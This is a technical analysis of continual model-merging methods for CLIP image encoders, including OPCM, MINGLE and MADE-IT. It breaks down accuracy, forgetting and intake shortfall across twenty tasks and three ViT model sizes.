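OPCM has the highest accuracy on every task set. Between eight and twenty tasks, its gap to the ceiling grows by 9.2 points, from 14.9 to 24.1. Of that increase, 7.3 points come from a larger gap just after each task is merged. Backward transfer (BWT) falls only from −6.3 to −7.8.

The final version of the study, *Merging on the Fly Without Retraining* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared at NeurIPS and reports the same overall accuracy improvement of 5–8%, which matches OPCM's lead of 5.1 to 8.0 points over task arithmetic here. One figure in the earlier version looks like a misprint. OPCM's accuracies on the twenty tasks average 65.2%, not the reported 65.7%, and changing its DTD accuracy from 40.4% to 50.4% would remove the difference.

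### Dilution of the task vectors

Much of the shortfall occurs because the merged model contains only a fraction of each task vector. The table shows these fractions for a run of twenty tasks. For OPCM, they apply to the vectors after projection and assume that λₜ = √t.

| Rule | 1st task, when added | 10th task, when added | 20th task, when added | Every task, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
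| Task arithmetic | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| OPCM | 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Adding a task vector at low strength increases the intake shortfall. If its strength then shrinks as more tasks are added, the resulting loss counts as forgetting. This explains why averaging and task arithmetic end within half a point of each other in accuracy at twenty tasks, even though averaging has a backward transfer (BWT) of −7.1 and task arithmetic has −3.4. Averaging shrinks the earlier vectors each time a task is added, whereas task arithmetic keeps their strength fixed, so any later loss under task arithmetic must come from the other vectors.

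OPCM's fraction is 0.22 because the method limits the distance from the pretrained weights. The sum of twenty orthogonal vectors of equal length is as long as one of them only if each is scaled by 1/√20, or about 0.22. Without the projection, such a fraction seems too large. In Tang and colleagues' tests of task arithmetic at twenty tasks, λ = 0.2 did worse than λ = 0.1.

Adding the vectors at full strength is far worse. When Qiu, Wang and colleagues did this, accuracy was 62.1%, 46.5% and 34.3% on the three sets, and the last two figures are below the untouched pretrained model's. They then filtered each new vector to remove its response to the input directions that earlier tasks used most. With this filter and no scaling down, accuracy at twenty tasks rose from 34.3% to 67.0%, slightly above OPCM's. The intake shortfall was still 16.9 points, almost the same as OPCM's, presumably because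 the filter also removes things the new task needs. Their full method, NUFILT, trains a small correction, without using any images, to restore some of what the filter removed. It reaches 83.6%, 78.0% and 71.0% on the three sets.

A method can forget more and still be more accurate. Lin and Kang (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential of Continual Model Merging*, move the merged model 1/t of the way towards the t-th copy. Moving in a straight line would be ordinary averaging, but their method, ODE-M, follows a curved path to avoid raising the error on 1,024 stored examples from the tasks seen so far. It reaches accuracies of 79.6%, 74.1% and 67.1%. At twenty tasks its BWT is −9.4, worse than OPCM's −7.8, but its intake shortfall is only 13.8 points, so it is 1.4 points more accurate than OPCM.

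Storing more than one merged set of weights reduces the loss of accuracy much further. Qiu, Wu and Tan (2026) argue in *Towards Adaptive Continual Model Merging via Manifold-Aware Expert Evolution* that orthogonal projection inevitably dilutes the model's knowledge of each task. Their method, MADE-IT, stores compressed versions of the task updates, combines only those that are similar and chooses among them for each image. It reaches accuracies of 87.1%, 84.3% and 81.4%, with a BWT of −3.8 at twenty tasks.

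These three later papers all reprint OPCM's ViT-B/32 averages unchanged. Two of them (Qiu, Wang and colleagues; Qiu, Wu and Tan) list task arithmetic at 60.0% instead of 60.6% at twenty tasks, but Tang and colleagues' per-task results support 60.6%.

### Why Ties-Merging has positive backward transfer

At fourteen tasks, Ties-Merging has a BWT of +1.9 but an accuracy of only 66.2%, 23.1 points below the ceiling. The small value of λ explains most of this. Averaging and OPCM start from a complete fine-tuned copy, but in this experiment Ties-Merging adds even the first task at a tenth of its strength. Accuracy on a task when it joins averages 64.4%, only 7.5 points above the zero-shot average, whereas separate fine-tuning adds 32.4 points. The model therefore has little to forget, and later tasks can still improve its accuracy on earlier ones. The house-number and handwritten-digit tasks may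 be an example, but Tang and colleagues did not test which tasks were responsible.

The eight-task results also suggest that λ affects BWT. Ties-Merging used a λ of 0.3 for eight tasks and had a BWT of −15.3. Task arithmetic used the same values of λ as Ties-Merging, and its BWT went from −9.6 at eight tasks to −1.3 at fourteen. BWT changed much less for OPCM and averaging, which do not use λ. The datasets changed along with λ, so this is not a controlled test.

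It is unclear exactly how Ties-Merging uses λ. The published formula multiplies the older tasks' combined update by λ again at every step, which would leave almost nothing of the earlier tasks when λ = 0.1. Yet at twenty tasks the method averages 82.0% on MNIST over the ten task orders, compared with 48.3% zero-shot, so the formula probably does not match the code.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues tested TSV-M, another merging method that relies on singular value decomposition. Its average accuracy on a task is about 88.9% when the task is added, close to the ceiling, but falls about 30 points to 58.8% once all twenty are merged, with a BWT of −31.7. Ties-Merging finishes about a point higher, although its accuracy on newly added tasks is much lower, because that accuracy hardly falls as more tasks are merged.

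### More tasks or harder tasks

The three sets differ in difficulty as well as size, so the fall in average accuracy alone is not enough to isolate the effect of adding tasks. Results for individual tasks in OPCM's twenty-task model help separate the effects of difficulty and size.

| Task | Zero-shot, % | OPCM, 20 tasks, % | Separate copy, % | Share of fine-tuning gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
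| MNIST | 48.3 | 90.2 | 99.6 | 82% |
| PCAM | 60.6 | 80.2 | 88.0 | 72% |
| EuroSAT | 45.0 | 71.7 | 99.1 | 49% |
| GTSRB | 32.5 | 56.0 | 98.9 | 35% |
| EMNIST | 12.0 | 22.4 | 95.6 | 12% |
| KMNIST | 10.0 | 18.3 | 98.2 | 9% |
| Cars | 59.6 | 51.1 | 78.5 | none |
| Food101 | 82.4 | 74.0 | 88.4 | none |

EMNIST and KMNIST, which are only in the twenty-task set, keep about a tenth of the accuracy that fine-tuning adds. Together they account for 7.7 of the 24.1 points between OPCM and the ceiling. Without them, average accuracy at twenty tasks would be between 70% and 71%, not far below the 71.9% at fourteen. Most of the fall from fourteen to twenty tasks therefore comes from including these two datasets in the average. Tang and colleagues suggest that they do badly because they differ most from the pretrained model and the other tasks.

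Adding tasks also lowers accuracy on the existing ones. The original eight tasks average 75.5% when OPCM merges only them, but about 64% in the twenty-task model. The datasets and their fine-tuned copies are the same in both cases, so harder tasks in the average cannot explain this loss of 11 or 12 points. When the models are merged by averaging, accuracy on those eight tasks also falls, from 66.3% to 57.3%. The six datasets added to reach fourteen tasks partly hide the loss by keeping the overall average higher, since the pretrained model already scores 68.7% on them. On Cars and Food101, the merged model scores more than eight points below CLIP before any fine-tuning, even though the merge includes a copy fine-tuned for each.

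### What shuffling the order controls for

Tang and colleagues also plot OPCM's average accuracy on the tasks merged so far, from one task to twenty. For ViT-B/32, it starts near 90% and ends at 65.7%. In a single fixed order, a drop could mean only that a difficult dataset had just been added. In a random order, each dataset is equally likely to occupy any position, so the expected zero-shot accuracy and ceiling of the tasks merged so far are the same at every step. The downward trend over many orders therefore reflects the number of tasks, which makes the curve better evidence about task count than a comparison of the three fixed sets.

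Averaging over ten task orders does not completely remove the differences between datasets, especially at the start of the curve. The first point is the mean accuracy of only ten fine-tuned copies, and the accuracy of a single copy ranges from 71.3% to 99.6% depending on the dataset.

After twenty tasks, OPCM's accuracy depends little on task order, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across orders. BWT varies more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Averaging produces the same final model in every order, as in the earlier one-weight example, but its BWT still has a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

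## The same twenty tasks in three model sizes

Tang and colleagues ran their merging experiments on ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, and concluded that larger models forget less, with ViT-L/14 showing the "most graceful degradation". After twenty tasks with OPCM, their projection method, ViT-L/14 ends 17.5 points below its ceiling, compared with 21.3 points for ViT-B/16 and 24.1 for ViT-B/32. Most of that advantage comes from ViT-L/14 taking in new tasks better. The evidence that it also loses less afterwards is good at eight tasks but weak at twenty.

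### Intake and forgetting under OPCM

The table splits each gap to the ceiling into its two parts, using the same equation as before. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten task orders.

| Model | Tasks | ACC | BWT | Gap to ceiling | Intake shortfall | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 75.5 | −6.3 ± 1.1 | 14.9 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| | 14 | 71.9 | −6.0 ± 1.0 | 17.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 |
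| | 20 | 65.7 | −7.8 ± 1.5 | 24.1 | 16.7 | 7.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 81.8 | −4.8 ± 0.7 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| | 14 | 77.1 | −5.1 ± 1.4 | 14.2 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
| | 20 | 70.3 | −6.3 ± 2.2 | 21.3 | 15.3 | 6.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 87.0 | −2.6 ± 1.0 | 7.3 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| | 14 | 83.5 | −4.3 ± 0.7 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| | 20 | 76.0 | −6.5 ± 1.8 | 17.5 | 11.3 | 6.2 |

At eight tasks, ViT-L/14 is 7.6 points closer to its ceiling than ViT-B/32, and 3.2 of those points come from less forgetting. At twenty tasks the difference is 6.6 points, and only 1.2 come from less forgetting. Compared with ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 forgets 1.9 points less at eight tasks but 0.2 points more at twenty, so its whole advantage over ViT-B/16 at twenty tasks comes from intake.

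Tang and colleagues cite a BWT of −2.6 at eight tasks as evidence of reduced forgetting, but this result does not hold for longer task sequences. Between eight and twenty tasks, the forgetting term grows by 3.9 points in ViT-L/14 and by less than 2 points in each of the smaller models.

Some of these differences could also be due to chance. Averaging over ten orders reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √10 compared with a single run. At eight tasks, the 3.7-point difference in BWT between ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 is about eight times its standard error. At twenty tasks, the difference is 1.3 points with a standard error of about 0.7, which is weak evidence at best, and the 0.2-point difference between ViT-L/14 and ViT-B/16 is too small to distinguish from chance.

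These estimates assume that each model size had its own random task orders. This is likely, because the software leaves the random seed unset by default, according to its documentation, *OPCM (Orthogonal Projection for Continual Merging)*. Using the same ten orders for all three sizes would make the comparison more precise.

### The other merging rules

The pattern at twenty tasks holds under all four rules, not just OPCM. ViT-L/14's intake shortfall is 5 to 6 points smaller than ViT-B/32's under each rule. The two models differ little in forgetting, and which one forgets more depends on the rule.

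| Rule, 20 tasks | Gap, ViT-B/32 | Gap, ViT-L/14 | Advantage of ViT-L/14 | From intake | From forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 28.7 | 22.4 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 29.2 | 23.2 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Ties-Merging | 29.9 | 25.2 | 4.7 | 6.0 | −1.3 |
| OPCM | 24.1 | 17.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 1.2 |

At eight tasks, the effect of model size depends on the merging rule. Under averaging, BWT improves with size, from −11.5 to −9.7 to −7.3. Under task arithmetic, the middle model does best, with −4.2 against −9.6 for ViT-B/32 and −7.1 for ViT-L/14. Ties-Merging gives −15.3, −5.5 and −13.0, but its results for the smallest and largest models vary so much with task order (standard deviations of 8.0 and 5.7) that they are weak evidence about the effect of size.

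A better merging rule may bring out more of the larger model's advantage. At twenty tasks, Lin and Kang's ODE-M reaches 70.4% with ViT-B/16 and 81.1% with ViT-L/14, which are 21.2 and 12.4 points below the models' respective ceilings. The larger model is thus 8.8 points closer to its ceiling than the smaller one, compared with 3.8 points closer under OPCM.

### The original eight tasks among twenty

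"Graceful degradation" suggests that accuracy falls more slowly as tasks are added, which is different from a smaller gap at the end. Between eight and twenty tasks, OPCM's average accuracy falls by 9.8 points in ViT-B/32, 11.5 in ViT-B/16 and 11.0 in ViT-L/14, so on these figures the largest model does not decline more slowly.

However, the larger set includes EMNIST and KMNIST, on which the pretrained ViT-L/14 is no better than the smaller models (12.3% and 9.7%). Tang and colleagues report results for each task, so the original eight can be checked separately, as with ViT-B/32.

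| Mean accuracy on the original eight tasks, % | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCM, only these eight merged | 75.5 | 81.8 | 87.0 |
| OPCM, all twenty merged | about 64 | 69.5 | 79.3 |
| Averaging, only these eight merged | 66.3 | 72.3 | 80.0 |
| Averaging, all twenty merged | 57.3 | 63.3 | 72.9 |

Under OPCM, with twelve extra tasks, ViT-L/14 scores 7.7 points lower on the original eight, compared with 12.3 for ViT-B/16 and 11 or 12 for ViT-B/32. With averaging, the drops are 7.1, 9.0 and 9.0 points, in the same order. These results are the study's best support for the claim of graceful degradation, but they do not show that ViT-L/14 forgets less. In a random order of twenty tasks, many of the original eight are added late and at low strength, so a lower score on them may mean that they were never fully incorporated.

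### Measured from the pretrained model

All the gaps so far start from the ceiling. Starting from zero-shot accuracy gives a less flattering picture of size.

| 20 tasks, OPCM | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy, % | 55.6 | 59.8 | 65.6 |
| Points added by merging | 10.1 | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| Points added by separate fine-tuning | 34.2 | 31.8 | 27.9 |
| Share of the fine-tuning gain kept | 30% | 33% | 37% |

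Merging twenty tasks adds about ten points of accuracy at all three model sizes. ViT-L/14 ends up 10.3 points more accurate than ViT-B/32, but it was already 10.0 points more accurate before fine-tuning. It keeps a larger share of the fine-tuning gain mainly because its higher starting accuracy makes that gain smaller.

Final accuracy, the gain over the pretrained model and the gap to the ceiling are useful for different questions, and none of them measures forgetting. Final accuracy matters most when choosing a model to deploy, and ViT-L/14 is well ahead on it. The gain matters most when deciding whether to merge at all, and it is ten points regardless of model size. The gap is the accuracy lost by keeping one model instead of twenty, and it is smallest for ViT-L/14.

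The larger model gains less from fine-tuning, so it has less to lose. Dividing the forgetting term by the fine-tuning gain adjusts for this. At twenty tasks, later merging removes 22% of the gain in ViT-B/32, 19% in ViT-B/16 and 22% in ViT-L/14, so the largest model does no better than the smallest. At eight tasks the shares are 13%, 11% and 8%, so ViT-L/14 still forgets the least after the adjustment.

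Comparing ratios of error rates can even reverse the ranking of model sizes. Merging raises the error rate of ViT-L/14 from 6.5% for the separate copies to 24.0%, a factor of 3.7, and that of ViT-B/32 from 10.2% to 34.3%, a factor of 3.4. The larger model's error rate therefore grows more as a ratio but less in percentage points (17.5 against 24.1). Neither scale is the only correct one, but a claim about size that holds on only one of them needs to specify which.

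The averages also conceal large differences between tasks. Calculated from the per-task accuracies, the share of the fine-tuning gain left in OPCM's twenty-task model is as follows:

| Task | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 35% | 35% | 61% |
| RESISC45 (land from above) | 16% | 24% | 43% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 49% | 52% | 50% |
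| PCAM (tissue samples) | 72% | 70% | 63% |
| Cars | none | none | 3% |

ViT-L/14 does much better on traffic signs, aerial images and scenes, no better on satellite images, and worse on tissue samples. On Cars it only returns to its zero-shot level, while ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 each fall more than eight points below theirs.

### Sequential fine-tuning

Tang and colleagues also ran sequential fine-tuning on all three models. The figures in brackets are the distances to the ceiling.

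| Accuracy, % | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 79.8 (10.6) | 67.4 (21.9) | 62.6 (27.2) |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.9 (9.5) | 72.2 (19.1) | 68.2 (23.4) |
| ViT-L/14 | 90.0 (4.3) | 70.9 (22.5) | 77.7 (15.8) |

With eight tasks, sequential fine-tuning is more accurate than OPCM for every model size. With twenty, it is still 1.7 points ahead for ViT-L/14 but behind for the other two sizes.

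Sequential fine-tuning would test forgetting more directly than merging, because a model usually learns a new task almost completely in ordinary training. If every task reached its ceiling when the model trained on it, the whole gap would be forgetting, and BWT at twenty tasks would be about −28.6, −24.6 and −16.6 for the three model sizes. That would be a far clearer size effect than any in the merged models. But the study reports no BWT for sequential fine-tuning, so the assumption is untested.

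With fourteen tasks, by contrast, ViT-L/14 is less accurate than ViT-B/16, further from its ceiling than either smaller model, and only 1.8 points above its zero-shot accuracy. Its accuracy is 6.8 points higher with twenty tasks than with fourteen. Adding tasks should not cause this increase, since the ceiling hardly changes and mean zero-shot accuracy drops by 3.5 points.

Task order is an obvious possible explanation, but the study doesn't make clear how many orders the researchers used for sequential fine-tuning. In one passage, they say they set the random seed to 42 and shuffled the tasks. The caption to the per-task results adds that they averaged ten runs, but contrasts this with the other methods, which they ran in ten different orders. That could mean ten runs in one order or ten orders drawn from one seed. The table gives a standard deviation for every merging rule but not for sequential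 fine-tuning.

The per-task results suggest that the models learned the twenty tasks in a single order. EuroSAT finishes at 98.7%, 99.1% and 99.2% in the three sizes, almost the same as its separate copies, while RESISC45, the other dataset of overhead images, finishes at 64.7%, 67.6% and 78.3%. EuroSAT was probably last or close to last. Across ten random orders, it would usually have come earlier and lost accuracy in some of them. If it did come last, its scores also show that all three models could still learn a new task fully after nineteen others.

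A shared order cannot by itself explain the dip at fourteen tasks. The same seed applied to the same list should give all three models the same order, and ViT-B/16 was not affected as badly. The order may have been particularly bad for ViT-L/14, one run may have gone wrong, or the figure may be a misprint. Per-task results exist only for the twenty-task runs, so they cannot show which explanation is right. *MINGLE* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reprints the sequential averages, again without a spread or BWT. For its own merging method, it reports using ten orders, with seeds 42 to 51.

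Even the largest model, ViT-L/14, forgets severely in the twenty-task run. On traffic signs it ends at 49.3%, slightly below the 50.5% it had before any training, whereas its separate copy reaches 99.2%. On CIFAR100 all three models finish below their zero-shot accuracy: ViT-L/14 by 14.6 points, ViT-B/32 by 23.5 and ViT-B/16 by 27.5. Larger size reduces the loss here, but the evidence is thin because the run probably used only one task order.

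### Do larger models have more room?

Tang and colleagues tentatively suggest that ViT-L/14 has an advantage because a model with more weights has more directions in which one task's update can lie without affecting the other tasks. They leave the relation between capacity and merging for future work.

A lack of dimensions can hardly be the constraint. Twenty task vectors need only twenty mutually orthogonal directions, and a single 768 by 768 matrix in ViT-B/32 has 589,824 dimensions.

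The cosine similarities between task vectors do not show the larger model using its extra capacity either. Most are as low in the other two models as in ViT-B/32, and Tang and colleagues describe those of ViT-L/14 as slightly lower overall. Averaging all 190 pairs in their published matrices gives 0.021 for ViT-B/32 and 0.019 for both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The average therefore falls slightly between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which have almost the same number of weights, and does not fall further in ViT-L/14, which has 3.5 times as many.

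These average cosines between task vectors are small, but much larger than those of random vectors. Two random vectors with n entries typically have a cosine of about 1/√n, which is 0.0001 for the two smaller models and 0.00006 for ViT-L/14. The measured averages are roughly 200 times as large in the smaller models and over 300 times as large in ViT-L/14, so fine-tuning evidently pushes the weights in partly shared directions, whatever the task. If the number of weights were what kept task vectors nearly orthogonal, the average should have dropped by nearly half from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, as it does for random vectors.

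The overlap also accumulates. With an average cosine of 0.02, the twentieth task vector has a cosine of about 0.07 with the sum of the previous nineteen. Removing this shared direction would still take away less than 1% of the vector's squared length. OPCM removes more than this one direction, but its scaling factor follows √t closely in all three sizes. The final merged model therefore keeps about the same fraction of each projected vector at every size, so weaker dilution cannot explain the better intake of ViT-L/14.

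A low cosine is in any case a poor guide to interference. For example, suppose two updates to a two-by-two matrix are zero except for a single 1, which is in the top left corner of one and the bottom left corner of the other. Their inner product is zero, so they are orthogonal, but both multiply the first input. If the first task's images activate that input, adding the second update changes the output for them.

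Qiu, Wang and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in ViT-B/16. For each layer and task, they found the main directions in which the image features vary and the input directions that the task vector responds to most strongly. Their affinity score runs from 0, when the two sets of directions have nothing in common, to 1, when the task vector's directions contain all of the data's. Task vectors matched their own data best, but some also matched other tasks' data. The overlap was moderate for EuroSAT and RESISC45 and low for SVHN and DTD.

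The room explanation could still hold in a narrower sense. A wider network has more input directions per layer (1,024 in ViT-L/14 against 768 in ViT-B/16), so different tasks might share fewer of them. Comparing the affinity scores of unrelated tasks in the two models would test this much better than comparing cosines between whole task vectors.

### Patch size

Comparing ViT-B/32 with ViT-L/14 mixes the effects of patch size and model size. ViT-B/16 helps separate them, because it is about as large as ViT-B/32 but has smaller patches.

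Under OPCM at twenty tasks, the gap to the ceiling shrinks by 2.8 points from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 and by another 3.8 points from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14. At eight tasks, it shrinks by 4.3 points and then 3.3. Around half of the apparent effect of size therefore appears between ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which are the same size. The forgetting term at twenty tasks falls only between these two models, by 1.4 points, and then rises by 0.2 from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14, although neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance.

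Smaller patches plausibly help because they preserve detail. Zero-shot accuracy on house numbers (SVHN) rises from 31.6% in ViT-B/32 to 52.0% in ViT-B/16, but only to 58.4% in ViT-L/14. On handwritten digits (MNIST), accuracy rises by 3.4 points in the first step and 24.6 in the second, so finer patches don't explain all of the improvement. The pretrained models also come from separate training runs, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of patch size.

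ViT-B/16 against ViT-L/14 is the fairest comparison of model size here, because the number of patches per image rises by less than a third. The larger model forgets less at eight tasks, where its BWT is 2.2 points better, a difference well beyond what chance would explain. Its 0.8-point lead at fourteen tasks could be due to chance, and at twenty tasks there is no difference. Comparing a Base and a Large model with the same patch size, merged in the same task orders, would show whether model size affects forgetting over long task sequences.

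## Gated experts: little forgetting, yet accuracy still falls

A merged model with one fixed set of weights applies the same mixture of task vectors to every image. MINGLE, the method of Qiu, Xu and colleagues, instead keeps a small module for each task and weights the modules according to the image. On the twenty-task CLIP benchmark, this removes nearly all forgetting. The model's final accuracy is still ten to thirteen points below that of the separate copies, because it learns each new task less fully as the number of tasks grows.

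### Experts and gates

MINGLE leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and adds an "expert" for each task to the linear layers of the image encoder. Each expert is a compressed task vector. To make it, MINGLE projects the task vector away from the earlier experts, much as OPCM does, and then keeps only its 64 strongest patterns. This reduces a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries to two thin matrices with 98,304 entries in total.

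Each expert Eᵢ has a gate, gᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where x is the vector entering the layer. With pretrained weights W₀, the layer's output after t tasks is

W₀x + g₁(x)E₁x + … + gₜ(x)Eₜx.

A new gate starts with w and b at zero, so at first its expert has no effect. MINGLE then trains only this gate, keeping the experts and older gates frozen. It trains for 50 steps on five unlabelled images per class from the new task. In place of labels, it uses the fine-tuned copy's class probabilities and trains the merged model's probabilities to move closer to them.

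Qiu, Xu and colleagues also prove that picking one expert per image beats any fixed mixture if wrong picks are rare enough or reduce accuracy little enough. If a tenth of the images go to a wrong expert and accuracy on those images drops by 50 points, overall accuracy falls by five points. The proof assumes a choice between complete models, whereas MINGLE adds up partial experts, so the proof motivates MINGLE's design but doesn't guarantee the same result.

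### Keeping new gates closed on old images

MINGLE forgets when a new gate opens on images from an old task, which are no longer available to test the gate on. To limit this, after each task it records the three main directions of each layer's inputs on that task's sample images. When it trains later gates, it removes the part of the gradient for w that lies along those directions.

Suppose the old task's inputs lie along u = (0.6, 0.8), and the new task calls for changing w by d = (1, 0). The projected change is

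d − (d·u)u = (0.64, −0.48).

Without the projection, the gate would rise by 1.2 for an old image with input (1.2, 1.6). With it, the rise is 0.64 × 1.2 − 0.48 × 1.6 = 0. But the projection also reduces the rise for a new image with input (1, 0) from 1 to 0.64, and changes to w cannot open the gate at all for a new image whose input lies along u. The projection is not applied to b, so changes to b can still open the gate a little on every image.

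The final method relaxes this constraint by multiplying the part to be removed by a factor λ between 0 and 1, which is smaller for directions in which the new task's gradient is large. With λ = 0.7, the change in the example becomes (0.748, −0.336), which raises the gate by 0.75 on the new image and by 0.36 on the old one. The published formula for the relaxed projection would keep only the old directions. This contradicts the description beside it and is presumably a misprint.

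The relaxation is mild at the default settings. MINGLE sets λ = exp(−S), where S is a running average that starts at zero and moves 1% of the way to the latest value at each step. After 50 steps S is at most 0.4, so at most a third of the gradient along an old direction gets through.

### What remains of the gap

A lightweight version puts experts only in the attention layers' input projections and the first layer of each two-layer network. Qiu, Xu and colleagues ran it on all three models, using ten task orders for each. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracies, the BWT and the ceilings.

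| Model | Tasks | ACC | BWT | Gap to ceiling | Intake shortfall | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 8 | 85.0 | −0.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| | 14 | 81.7 | −0.4 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| | 20 | 77.1 | −1.3 | 12.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8 | 87.0 | −0.1 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| | 14 | 84.7 | −0.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| | 20 | 81.6 | −1.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | 8 | 91.4 | −0.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
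| | 14 | 89.2 | −0.4 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| | 20 | 83.6 | −1.5 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 1.4 |

At twenty tasks, forgetting accounts for only about a tenth of the gap, compared with roughly a third under OPCM. ViT-L/14 is still the most accurate model, but its gap is the same as ViT-B/16's, and it forgets no less than the others. Forgetting is already so small that a larger model could reduce it only slightly. Results are similar for the full version of MINGLE, with BWT of −2.2, −1.9 and −2.6 from the smallest model to the largest. (Qiu, Wu and Tan report the ViT-L/14 figure, along with an accuracy of 85.5%.)

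As with OPCM, harder datasets explain only part of the growing shortfall. In ViT-B/32, accuracy on the original eight tasks averages 85% to 86% when MINGLE merges only those tasks, but 79.7% when it merges all twenty. In ViT-L/14, it falls from 91.4% to 86.7%. Average forgetting of one or two points cannot account for most of these drops, so the model evidently incorporates later tasks less well.

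| Accuracy, ViT-B/32, 20 tasks, % | Zero-shot | OPCM | MINGLE | Separate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 32.5 | 56.0 | 91.8 | 98.9 |
| KMNIST | 10.0 | 18.3 | 65.2 | 98.2 |
| EMNIST | 12.0 | 22.4 | 50.4 | 95.6 |
| Cars | 59.6 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 78.5 |
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 60.6 | 80.2 | 66.9 | 88.0 |

MINGLE's biggest gains over OPCM are on the tasks that OPCM hardly absorbed. But KMNIST and EMNIST still account for 3.9 of the 12.7 missing points, and Cars stays just below its zero-shot accuracy. MINGLE does much worse than OPCM on PCAM, possibly because PCAM has only two classes, so its gates train on ten images. However, RenderedSST2 also has two classes and keeps two thirds of its fine-tuning gain.

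### What each safeguard costs

Qiu, Xu and colleagues added the parts of MINGLE one at a time in ViT-B/16. Their twenty-task results can be split to show how each part affects how well the model learns new tasks and how much it forgets old ones.

| Version | ACC | BWT | Accuracy when added | Intake shortfall | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, no gate training | 70.6 | −1.3 | 71.8 | 19.8 | 1.2 |
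| Gates trained, old gates free to change | 76.7 | −12.8 | 88.9 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Old gates frozen | 76.2 | −6.8 | 82.7 | 8.9 | 6.5 |
| Hard constraint added | 78.3 | −0.2 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 0.2 |
| Relaxed constraint (full MINGLE) | 81.9 | −1.9 | 83.7 | 7.9 | 1.8 |

With no protection, the model learns each new task almost completely but later forgets much of it. Freezing the old gates halves the forgetting, but the shortfall in learning new tasks grows by about as much, so final accuracy barely changes. Adding the hard constraint nearly eliminates forgetting and increases the shortfall by another four points. Relaxing that constraint adds 1.6 points of forgetting but reduces the shortfall by 5.2 points, which makes the full method the most accurate.

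The shortfall jumps when the old gates freeze, which suggests that old experts interfere with new tasks. The constraint only protects old tasks from new experts. A traffic-sign gate trained before any satellite images arrived may open on them, and training can no longer correct this once the gate is frozen.

Compressing the experts is an unlikely cause. In ViT-B/32 with eight tasks, raising the number of patterns from 64 to 128 improves accuracy by only 0.1 points, and keeping all 768 lowers it from 85.0% to 83.7%. Fine-tuning the copies independently may matter more. On a different benchmark of eleven tasks, MINGLE's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 85.8% when each copy started from the previous task's weights.

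### Extra parameters and unlabelled images

MINGLE's storage grows with every task. In ViT-B/32, the lightweight version adds about 6.5 million parameters per task and the full version about 10.7 million. At that rate, the full version would hold roughly 300 million parameters in total after twenty tasks, as many as the image encoder of ViT-L/14. Gate training is fast, taking 65 to 78 seconds on one graphics card to merge eight tasks.

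The method also needs images from each new task when its copy arrives. Qiu, Xu and colleagues take five per class from the test set, without their labels, which for Cars and DTD is about an eighth of that set. Picking exactly five per class requires knowing each image's class, and a user with unlabelled images would not know it. This probably matters little, since one image per class works nearly as well in ViT-B/16.

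Because the gates depend on the input, they can work poorly on unusual images. In a four-task test with ViT-B/32, MINGLE had higher average accuracy than OPCM under all seven kinds of image corruption. On EuroSAT with impulse noise, however, its accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 57.1% for OPCM.

The benchmark makes gating look more necessary than it is. Each test set's list of class names identifies the task, so a system allowed to use that list could switch on the matching expert without any forgetting. Gates are useful when the image encoder has to work without the list.

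### Later methods and model size

MADE-IT, from Qiu, Wu and Tan, has the highest accuracy on this benchmark at all three model sizes. It addresses MINGLE's growing storage and need for images. MADE-IT merges two experts when their main directions overlap enough. Early layers share a few experts, while later layers keep more. At test time, it runs the image through the pretrained model and picks the experts whose input directions best match the resulting features, so no gates need training.

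*SAFE-Merge* (Qiu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) has the best results for a single model that does not grow. Its method discards the weight changes most likely to damage pretrained knowledge, then trains a small correction, without images, to restore what the new task lost. The paper's comparison also covers, at all three sizes, NUFILT, TSV-M and Iso-C, which tries to keep any one task from dominating the merged update. The table adds ODE-M, the curved-path method of Lin and Kang.

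| 20 tasks | ACC, B/32 | ACC, B/16 | ACC, L/14 | BWT, B/32 | BWT, B/16 | BWT, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADE-IT | 81.4 | 83.0 | 89.6 | −3.8 | −3.0 | −1.7 |
| MINGLE, lightweight | 77.1 | 81.6 | 83.6 | −1.3 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| SAFE-Merge | 73.5 | 78.4 | 84.7 | −8.2 | −8.3 | −6.3 |
| NUFILT | 71.0 | 78.1 | 84.7 | −8.9 | −7.1 | −4.6 |
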